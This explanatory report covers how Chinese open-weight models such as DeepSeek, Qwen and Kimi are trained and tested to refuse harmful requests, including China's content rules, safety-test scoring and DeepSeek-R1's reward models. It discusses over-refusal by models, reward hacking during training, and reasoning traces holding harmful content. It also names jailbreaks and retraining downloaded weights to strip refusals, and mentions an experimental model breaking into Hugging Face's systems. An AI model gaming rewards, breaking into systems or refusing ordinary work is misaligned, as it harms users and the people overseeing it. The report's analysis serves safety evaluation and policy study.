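# Harmlessness Tuning of Qwen, DeepSeek and Other Chinese Open-Weight Models

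## Open weights, refusal training and how safety tests are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, consist mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer sets by training the model on text. The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese companies regularly publish their models' weights, and the models have spread widely. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's (2026) *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

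After the main training on text, developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a phishing campaign, which is called harmlessness tuning. Chinese rules also require services open to the public to refuse requests on politically sensitive subjects. How well a refusal holds up depends partly on the training and partly on where the safeguard is, since some of the safeguards in a chatbot app are outside the model.

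### What a download contains

An open-weight release is a set of files with the model's parameters and a little code to run them. Developers usually keep back the training data and training code, as Hall notes, so the common label "open source" is inexact. Anyone with the files can study the model, run it offline and train it further, either for their own task or to remove its refusals. The developer gets no notice of any of this and cannot take the release back.

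The largest of these models are far too big for a home computer. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Many people therefore use open-weight models through someone else's server, which may not belong to the developer. The American chip maker NVIDIA (2026) offered the August version of V4 Pro on its own site eleven days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models.

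### Two places for a safeguard

Training can build a safeguard into a model's weights by adjusting them so that the model tends to refuse harmful requests. Every copy starts out with that tendency, wherever it runs.

The provider's server can also run a service filter, which is software that checks a conversation and can block or retract an answer. When a user types a request into a chatbot's website, the filter may check the request first and stop it there. If the request passes, the model writes its answer, and the filter may check that too, cutting it off or replacing it with a stock apology. If half an answer vanishes from the screen, the filter removed it, and the model itself had not refused. DeepSeek calls its filter a "risk control system", and auditors tend to speak of "guardrails". The filter does not come with downloaded weights.

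This distinction matters to outside developers, who mostly use an API, the interface through which one program calls a model on another company's server. In November 2026 DeepSeek (2026) began offering its app's functions, including safety, through the API. A product built on a DeepSeek model may therefore have DeepSeek's safety check, another company's, or none.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk-management policy that covers the release of model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API, and tests any candidate for open release without the service-level safeguards. The policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's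 DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) gives the conditions for open release. A model weaker in an area than the strongest existing open-weight model may be released once it passes the applicable safety assessment. One that matches or beats that model, but remains below the best closed models, needs further analysis, mitigation and the approval of an internal ethics committee with at least seven members. If a model matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek may publish its weights only after finding and documenting a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's own red lines.

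These tiers depend on what a model can do, and its refusals do not lower its tier. That seems right for weights that anyone can retrain, because retraining may remove the refusals but not the ability. The policy is a company's own rule, though, and every DeepSeek release listed below predates it.

### The developers and their main releases

Most of the evidence on refusals concerns four Chinese developers. The DeepSeek dates come from the release log in the company's API documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

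- DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, on 20 January 2025. R1-0528, an update of R1, followed on 28 May 2025, V3.1 on 21 August 2025 and V3.2 on 1 December 2025. V4 Pro exists in two versions, the preview of 24 April 2026 and the full release of 13 August 2026, which auditors label 0424 and 0813. The newest are smaller: V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, on 10 September 2026 and a revision of it on 17 October. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the launch, notes that V4.1-Flash carries the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.
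- Alibaba, the internet company, makes the Qwen models. Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024 and Qwen3 from April 2025. Qwen3.8-Max came on 3 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Alibaba published the weights of the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash later that month. The flagship Qwen4-Max followed in November, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept this one closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. The latest Qwen that anyone can download is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on 4 December.
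- Moonshot AI makes Kimi. It announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. The weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
- Z.ai makes the GLM models. GLM 5.3 was in use by September 2026, when DeepSeek named it among the domestic rivals that V4.1-Flash had beaten on some benchmarks (China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) has the comparison).

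Moonshot has also tried limiting a model's abilities as an alternative to refusal. In October it launched an upgraded Kimi with a deliberately limited ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). No prompt can elicit a skill that a model lacks, although further training might restore it.

### How training produces a refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including harmful instructions, and does not consistently refuse harmful requests.

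In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects pairs of requests and good responses, then adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. For harmlessness, the pairs match harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. The model learns this pattern and applies it to new requests, more reliably when they resemble the training examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a reward model (a second model, often trained on people's preferences between answers) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A safety reward model scores answers as safe or unsafe. If developers used only this score, the model could get top scores by refusing any request that looks risky, because a flat refusal is nearly always safe. Developers therefore combine the safety score with a helpfulness score, and the balance between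 the two largely determines how often the finished model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

Before answering, reasoning models write a reasoning trace in which they break the problem into parts, try approaches and correct themselves. If training rewards only the final answer, the reward does not push the trace towards safety, and the trace may contain harmful material that the answer leaves out.

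In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, called the distilled model, on the outputs of a larger one. If those outputs are mostly worked mathematics and code, they contain few refusals for the smaller model to learn from, and the training may weaken its existing tendency to refuse.

These methods change how likely a model is to output what it learned in pretraining, but none of them reliably deletes that knowledge. A jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, can therefore work by making the request unlike the cases in which training made refusal the likely response.

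### How a safety test is scored

A test needs a set of harmful requests, a way to put them to the model and a judge to score the answers. Tests of Chinese models most often use HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. It has 510 entries, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and harassment. A hundred of the text entries ask for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so a high failure rate can include many failures that have little to do with physical danger.

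The judge may be a person, but with thousands of answers it is usually another language model with instructions on what counts as harmful. There are three outcomes:

- unsafe: the answer gives the harmful help
- safe answer: the model engages with the subject and leaves the harmful part out, as when a question about making a toxic gas gets an explanation of which cleaning products never to mix
- refusal: the model declines

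Many tests, including HarmBench with its own judge, record only whether an answer was harmful, so they don't capture the important difference between a refusal and a safe answer. For example, two hypothetical models might each get 100 harmful requests and then 100 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

| | Unsafe | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmless requests refused |
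|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 81 | 15 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 94 | 58 |

Models A and B both have an unsafe rate of 4 per cent on the harmful requests. Model A answers with care, while model B refuses nearly everything, including more than half of the harmless requests. It would be wrong to call the models equally safe from the unsafe rate alone, or to call model B much safer from the refusal rate alone. Over-refusal also hinders security work. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hall recounts that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for the investigation.

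The unsafe rate is the share of all test answers that the judge finds harmful, with or without an attack, so it also depends on which answers are counted. If the tester counts all 200 answers in the example, and none of the answers to harmless requests is harmful, the rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent although neither model has changed. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when an attack is used. If a jailbreak raised model A's unsafe answers from 4 to 30 and model B's from 4 to 70, their attack success rates would be 30 and 70 per cent. Testers also differ in how many tries they allow. If each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker allowed 20 tries succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

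Safety scores are also subject to sampling error and judging error. If a model gives 4 unsafe answers in 100, the usual 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from roughly 2 to 10 per cent, so a gap of two or three points between models on a test of that size means little. A judge that catches nine in ten unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would report about 8 unsafe answers for this model (3.6 real ones and 4.8 false alarms), twice the true number. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported total when a model gives few unsafe answers, so very low unsafe rates are the hardest to compare.

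### Why hosted and downloaded tests disagree

Tests of a hosted service measure the model together with whatever the provider has put around it, unlike tests of downloaded weights, which measure the model alone. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, approximated this comparison by testing the August version of V4 Pro through an API with and without guardrails. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not design or edit, reports that guardrails raised the model's robustness to jailbreaks by between 18.2 and 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. These gains are larger than many of the widely reported gaps between rival models.

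Filters are one of several causes. A provider may put hidden instructions before every conversation, and another company hosting the same weights may use different ones or none. The model behind a name can also change. DeepSeek (2026) kept the same API name when it replaced the April preview of V4 Pro with the August release, so a tester who sent the same requests to that name in July and September was testing two different models. Downloaded weights stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test on them years later.

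A tester who gets a refusal from a model's website often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. To find out, someone has to run the weights without the filter and repeat the prompt.

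## What Chinese rules require a model to refuse

Chinese regulation affects both the refusals trained into a model's weights and the filter on the server. A 2023 regulation sets general duties, and a technical standard turns them into a list of risks, banks of test questions and pass marks. Both apply to services open to the public in mainland China. It is less clear what they require of a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

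### The Interim Measures of 2023

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are China's first regulation specifically for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. They took effect on 15 August 2023 (Zhang 2023, *China*, Law Library of Congress).

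According to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, providers must make sure that generated content agrees with "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official set of national and civic values. Their services must not generate or spread illegal, harmful or false information, or harm public safety, social stability or individual rights. Providers must also prevent discrimination, protect privacy, label AI-generated content and handle complaints.

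Article 17 also requires a security assessment, and providers must file with the authorities and submit the results. The filing rules apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot.

Under Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the law firm Sidley's English translation, the Measures apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio, video and other content for the public within the territory of the People's Republic. In Chinese legal usage, this phrase means the mainland, without Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. The Measures do not cover research and development or company tools that never reach the public. A German firm that runs Qwen on its own server for German customers has no duties under them.

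### The standard behind the filing

Phrases such as "socialist core values" are too broad to test a model against, so National Technical Committee 260, which handles cybersecurity standards, released a more detailed text, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, the text sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

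A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it. The standard keeps the risk list and pass marks of TC260-003 and adds a long appendix listing the records an assessor should inspect and the results to expect. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, although according to its introduction it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies replace their models.

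Some companies helped draft the documents their models are tested against. The listed drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud for both documents, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) for the 2024 one and DeepSeek for the 2025 one. Moonshot is in neither list.

### One list of 31 risks

Both documents list 31 risks, in five groups, in an appendix. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might lead a model to produce such content, with a minimum number for each risk.

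| Group | Risks | What the group includes | Questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against socialist core values | 8 | subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
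| Commercial violations | 5 | infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | danger to physical or mental health, defamation, breach of privacy, misuse of a person's likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | grossly inaccurate content, content of no help to the user | 20 |

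The list therefore includes political content alongside harms that any Western developer would recognise. Incitement to overthrow the socialist system is in the same group as the promotion of terrorism. Some entries are very broad. "Harming the national image" could cover a good deal of ordinary criticism, and the last entry in the group covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Together the first two groups account for at least 850 of the 2,000 questions.

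The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may make it seem more natural in Chinese than in English to group separatism with instructions for violence. The grouping also affects harmlessness tuning, because GB/T 45654 suggests that developers build a dataset of safety annotations and fine-tune the model on it, and recommends that the annotation rules cover all 31 risks. A developer that does this teaches the model to avoid both separatism and instructions for violence in the same training run.

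The list also affects pretraining. Providers must not collect data from a source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which the standard ties mainly to the 29 risks in the first four groups. They must then filter what they collect. In a manual check of at least 4,000 sampled items, at least 96 per cent must be free of such content. In a second check, which uses keywords or classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on at least a tenth of the data, the minimum is 98 per cent. A model may therefore know little about some political subjects before any refusal training starts.

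### The question banks and the pass marks

A provider needs two more question banks to test refusal. They follow the rule that the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy information, and must answer all others.

| Test | Bank, at least | Sample, at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses 95 per cent or more |
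| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | refuses 5 per cent or fewer |
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by technical means | 90 per cent or more of the answers free of all 31 risks |

The must-refuse bank covers the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. The must-answer bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

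If a provider uses the smallest permitted banks and runs every question, the model must refuse at least 475 of the 500 questions in the must-refuse bank and no more than 25 of the 500 in the must-answer bank. With samples of 300, it must refuse at least 285 must-refuse questions and no more than 15 must-answer questions. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the must-refuse test but fails the must-answer test.

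The 5 per cent ceiling is thus a fairly strict limit on over-refusal. It applies to subjects a cautious developer might want to avoid, such as the political system and national heroes. The model has to answer questions about them without harming the national image or undermining social stability, and the easiest way to do both is to train it to give the official account. A question about how the National People's Congress works would suit the must-answer bank, and a request for a leaflet calling for its overthrow the must-refuse bank. The standard lets the provider, which writes both banks, decide where to put many historical questions that fall between those two.

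The refusal test also gives no credit for a safe answer that is not a refusal. If the harmful requests in the earlier example had come from the must-refuse bank, model A, which mostly gave safe answers, would have scored 15 per cent against a required minimum of 95. Neither document defines a refusal, so an assessor might count some careful answers as refusals, but the test still favours flat refusals on these 17 risks.

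Because the pass marks apply to a whole sample, a model can fail badly on one subject and still pass. It could answer all 20 questions on promoting terrorism and refuse the other 480 in the bank, for a refusal rate of 96 per cent. In the test of generated content, harmful answers to all 50 terrorism questions would account for 50 of the 200 failures that the full bank allows. The score also ignores severity, so a defamatory sentence and a bomb recipe each count as one failure.

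A model with a refusal rate near 95 per cent may pass or fail depending on which questions are drawn. If it refuses exactly 475 of the 500 questions, a random draw of 300 will include more than 15 of the 25 it answers about four times in ten, and the model will fail. If it refuses only 465, it still has roughly one chance in 40 of passing. A provider would therefore want a refusal rate somewhat above 95 per cent before it files.

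TC260-003 lets the provider assess itself or hire a third party. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. A provider that misses a requirement can explain what it did instead, or how it plans to comply, and the overall result is then "partially met". The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent mark for generated content in the main text and moves the two refusal marks to the appendix of reference methods.

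The pass marks are therefore weak evidence of how safe a particular model is. Two providers can both report 96 per cent on question banks of very different difficulty. The marks are better evidence of what developers have to aim for, and they explain why a Chinese model might have political refusals in its weights.

### Which duties reach the weights

Both documents define model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing, and the 90 per cent mark applies to that output. If assessors follow this wording, a provider cannot pass by filtering out bad answers afterwards and has to change what the model itself produces. A system prompt might still help, because it does not process the output. Read literally, the definition also covers reasoning traces, though neither document mentions them.

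Providers can meet other duties only on the server. They must check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. TC260-003 called for providers to act, for example by suspending service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set and announce its own limit. Providers also need staff to monitor the service.

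The 2025 standard has rules for models that run on a user's device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, install a module that checks output against keywords and keeps logs, and send updates whenever the device is online. Those rules suit a phone maker's assistant, but not weights downloaded from Hugging Face, which the developer cannot update.

### What the tests leave out

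The main gap in the assessment is that it doesn't measure how well a model resists jailbreaks. The 2025 standard requires providers to monitor input continuously for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. The assessor checks this by reviewing documentation of the monitoring system, the plan for detecting attacks, and the logs, but does not have to attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed. A model could therefore pass if it refused 98 per cent of plainly worded questions but answered most of the same questions when they were disguised.

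The required tests also omit dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But it required no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. A question about nerve agents could still enter a question bank under terrorism, national security or danger to health, but providers don't have to include one. Even a good set of such questions would measure the model's refusals, not its abilities.

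The 2025 standard requires the banks to cover every language that the service supports, which TC260-003 did not explicitly require. People who download a model may use it in languages that the Chinese service does not offer, which the assessment would not cover.

### Do published weights count as a service?

Neither document mentions open-weight release, and their definitions can be read as covering it or not. Both define a service provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc." A set of weights is not an interface. Many of the duties also assume a continuing connection to users, and a provider cannot suspend people who run the model on their own computers or have staff monitor their use. However, the "etc." leaves the definition open, and a model that anyone can download is available to the public in the ordinary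 sense. The reading that excludes open-weight release seems stronger, since it fits the rest of the text better.

The question has mattered less than one might expect for the large developers, because they also run public chatbots in China and have to assess and file the models behind them. It is simple for them to publish the same weights. But neither standard requires the published version to match the filed one, so a developer could train a less restricted model for foreign users. Companies may also have their own reasons for deciding separately on online deployment and open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires a separate approval for each.

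A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights is clearly a service provider and takes on all the duties itself. Under TC260-003, a provider using another developer's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) had to use one that had been filed. This gave developers a commercial reason to file their open-weight models, because domestic customers could not otherwise use them in public products. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

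### Beijing's stance on open weights

Even if the current rules hardly affect the release of weights, Beijing could write new ones. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief, that government support had contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to last. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that by July 2026 policy analysts were warning that regulation might soon change.

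The following month, Graham Webster, who worked on the Stanford brief, took up the question in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). He points out that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called for security and controllability after calling for the encouragement of "open source and openness", which some observers had taken as a full endorsement of open weights. The Interim Measures also commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk.

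Webster considers two developments that might lead officials to stop open-weight releases. People most often raise political dissent, which Webster finds unlikely. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whatever software wrote the message. The strongest models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars, and some political restrictions are already trained into the weights. This argument is persuasive for mass mobilisation but weaker for someone reading uncensored answers at home, since smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Even so, such private use may not worry officials enough to stop releases.

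The other is cyber risk, and Webster thinks it entirely possible that this will tip the balance towards control. It had not done so by August 2026, when a US–UK government assessment still rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as lagging significantly.

Two months later, on 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The additions include 23 AI technologies. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry counts open-sourcing as a form of technology export, but one that gets an automatic licence, approved more or less on application. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they export anything on the list.

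According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, the thresholds for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter threshold, although its weights were public before the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by late October.

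The draft separates services from weights more clearly than the content rules do. According to the ministry's answers in Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), foreign access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would not count as technology export, but installing the model on servers abroad would. The draft is export law and does not settle what "service" means in the Interim Measures, but it does suggest that officials regard a release of weights as a transfer of technology.

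None of the thresholds depends on what a model refuses. However, the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Webster had these cyber abilities in mind, and the content standard has no test for them.

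## How the developers say they train refusals

The Chinese standard suggests that developers collect safety annotations and fine-tune their models on them, but it lets each company choose the method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, describes one such method. The report is mostly about teaching a model to reason and has only a few paragraphs on harmlessness training, but they are specific enough to estimate roughly how much safety training R1 received.

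### The stages of R1's training

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The chat version of V3 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 therefore started without V3's trained refusals, and DeepSeek had to teach it to refuse again. V3-Base may have learned to refuse a little during pretraining, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and a few of those may have been refusals.

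DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. A program checked each answer against a known solution or a set of software tests and rewarded the correct ones. None of these rewards concerned harm, so R1-Zero had no harmlessness tuning. It reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

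| Stage | What DeepSeek trained on | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning ("cold start") | thousands of worked problems, based on R1-Zero's reasoning | not an aim |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | problems whose answers a program can check | not an aim |
| 3. Supervised fine-tuning | about 800,000 examples, 22 per cent of them general | possible, through reused V3 data |
| 4. Second reinforcement learning | checkable problems and, in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, general questions | safety reward model |

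Guo and colleagues call the reasoning in the first stage "human-aligned", meaning that it reads like a person thinking aloud. The term does not refer to safety training. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve each problem several times and kept the solutions with correct final answers. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote the reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. The second stage added a reward for keeping to one language.

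Refusals may have entered the training data in the third stage. Three quarters of that stage's 804,745 examples are mathematics or code. The 177,812 general examples are much shorter and make up about 6 per cent of the text. For the general examples, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data on tasks "such as writing, factual QA, self-cognition, and translation" (self-cognition means questions about the model itself). The list does not mention refusals, but it is not exhaustive, and V3's data probably included some refusals.

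DeepSeek names harmlessness as a goal only for the fourth stage. That stage's general questions include 12,000 on harmlessness, alongside a larger set on helpfulness.

### Two reward models

Because a program cannot check harmlessness the way it can check a sum, DeepSeek trained two reward models for general questions, one for helpfulness and one for safety, using different kinds of data for each.

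DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that their position would not affect the result, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference. It also balanced the overall lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favour long answers.

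To train its safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. The model learned to classify one answer at a time (point-wise training), whereas the helpfulness model learned by comparing pairs of answers (pairwise training).

The difference shows in the standard forms of the two methods. Let s be the score that the reward model gives an answer, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then reduces these quantities, called losses:

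- pairwise: −log σ(s of the better answer − s of the worse answer)
- point-wise, for an answer labelled safe: −log σ(s)
- point-wise, for an answer labelled unsafe: −log (1 − σ(s))

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Scores of 7 and 5 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 0, so a high score shows only that an answer is better than some other answer, not that it is good. This works for helpfulness, which is a matter of degree, but it would work badly for safety. If a user asks how to build a bomb and both answers contain working instructions, a pairwise judge still has to prefer one of them, while a point-wise model can give both a low score.

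Point-wise labels do not distinguish a flat refusal from a careful safe answer, so training on them alone does not teach a model to prefer the careful answer.

An appendix to the report conflicts with this account by describing both reward models as trained on ranked responses, which would make the safety model pairwise too. The main text is probably correct, since it is more specific and contrasts the two methods directly.

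### What the safety model scores

The helpfulness model scores only the final answer because, Guo and colleagues explain, they wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning trace. If R1 works out the steps of a poison synthesis in its trace and then refuses to give them, the safety model can still mark the response as unsafe. DeepSeek's training therefore put some pressure on R1 to keep its reasoning safe, but only tests of the traces can show how well this worked.

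Giving the whole response one score doesn't show whether the trace or the answer was at fault. The safety model may also have had to score responses up to four times as long as any it was trained on. DeepSeek capped the helpfulness model's training examples at 8,192 tokens and used the same settings for the safety model, but set no limit when the reward models scored R1's output. R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens per response in the first reinforcement-learning stage, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. The mismatch probably mattered little for short refusals and more for long, wandering traces.

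### How the score becomes training

The total reward in the fourth stage has three terms:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

| Term | How DeepSeek calculates it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning reward | accuracy score + format score |
| General reward | reward-model score + format score |
| Language reward | words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning trace |

A harmlessness question has no correct solution to check, so its reward comes from the safety score, the format score and the language reward. The format score measures whether the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

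DeepSeek put each general question used to train R1 in either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the answers. Developers often score each answer for both safety and helpfulness. Under DeepSeek's method, refusing a harmless request loses points only if that request is in the helpfulness set. Ordinary requests for help with an essay would do little to stop R1 from refusing a question about killing a computer process, because they look so different. To prevent that kind of over-refusal, the helpfulness set would need harmless questions that sound dangerous.

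On the must-refuse questions, the Chinese standard credits only refusals, while any safe answer should earn a good safety score. If DeepSeek wanted R1 to reach the 95 per cent mark without a filter, it had to either teach the model to refuse outright on those subjects by other means, such as supervised examples, or write its guidelines so that anything but a refusal counted as unsafe.

The reward then passes through an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question the model writes 16 responses, and the algorithm compares each one's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

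advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the safety model scores a safe response 1 and an unsafe one 0, and that the other terms are equal.

| Safe responses out of 16 | Advantage of each safe response | Advantage of each unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
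| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training sharply lowers the probability of a single unsafe response among 15 safe ones. But if all 16 responses are safe, or all 16 are unsafe, the model learns nothing from the question. The most useful harmlessness questions are therefore those the model still answers safely only some of the time. A plainly worded request for bomb instructions may soon stop contributing because the model always refuses it, and a cleverly disguised one contributes only if the model sometimes refuses it.

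Actual reward models give graded scores, which creates another problem. Sixteen safe responses might score between 0.97 and 0.99. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes those differences as large as the gap between safe and unsafe responses in the table, unless the format or language terms vary more. The model then learns the reward model's slight preferences, perhaps for a stock apology, even though all the responses were already safe.

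### Why DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps

DeepSeek used the general questions and their reward models only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with such rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developer wanted. A reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and longer training gives the trained model more chances to exploit its errors. In safety training, this could produce responses that sound cautious but contain the harmful material, or refusals of anything that looks risky.

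DeepSeek had avoided reward models for the reasoning tasks, partly for the same reason. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotators to create supervised examples, then ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It describes the lack of robust reward models for such tasks as an open problem. The 400-step limit is therefore better evidence of how much DeepSeek trusted its reward models than of how safe R1 was by then.

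The first reinforcement-learning stage used 32 questions per step. If the second stage did too, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, including mathematics and code. If DeepSeek also drew questions in proportion to the size of each dataset, R1 saw between 900 and 1,000 harmlessness questions, and the safety model scored about 15,000 responses to them. R1 would then never have seen most of the 12,000 harmlessness questions. DeepSeek may have given them more weight, but the limit of 12,800 for all questions would still apply.

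This is not much for a set of risks as broad as the 31 in the Chinese standard, but it doesn't show that R1's refusals were weak. Some refusals probably came from the supervised examples in the third stage. A few hundred steps can also change a model a lot. Between the third stage and the finished R1, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent. The gain is consistent with the introduction of preference rewards, although Guo and colleagues do not isolate their effect from the rest of the fourth stage. Their stage-by-stage results include no safety benchmark, so refusals can't be compared in the same way.

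The timing also helped, because further training can weaken refusals, even on harmless material. DeepSeek put the safety rewards at the end, so no long run of mathematics and code training came after them. A safety stage of the same length placed earlier would probably have had less effect on the finished model.

R1's reinforcement-learning questions were all in Chinese or English, so whether it refuses a harmful request in Swahili depends on how well the training carries over to other languages. Most of the supervised examples were single exchanges, which Guo and colleagues say may limit R1 in longer conversations. They are referring to its general ability, but its refusals could also be less reliable, since an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.

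DeepSeek also acknowledges two limits that more steps would not have removed. A jailbreak can still get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and the model's reasoning ability can make those plans more workable. Anyone with the weights can also damage the model's protections by training it further.

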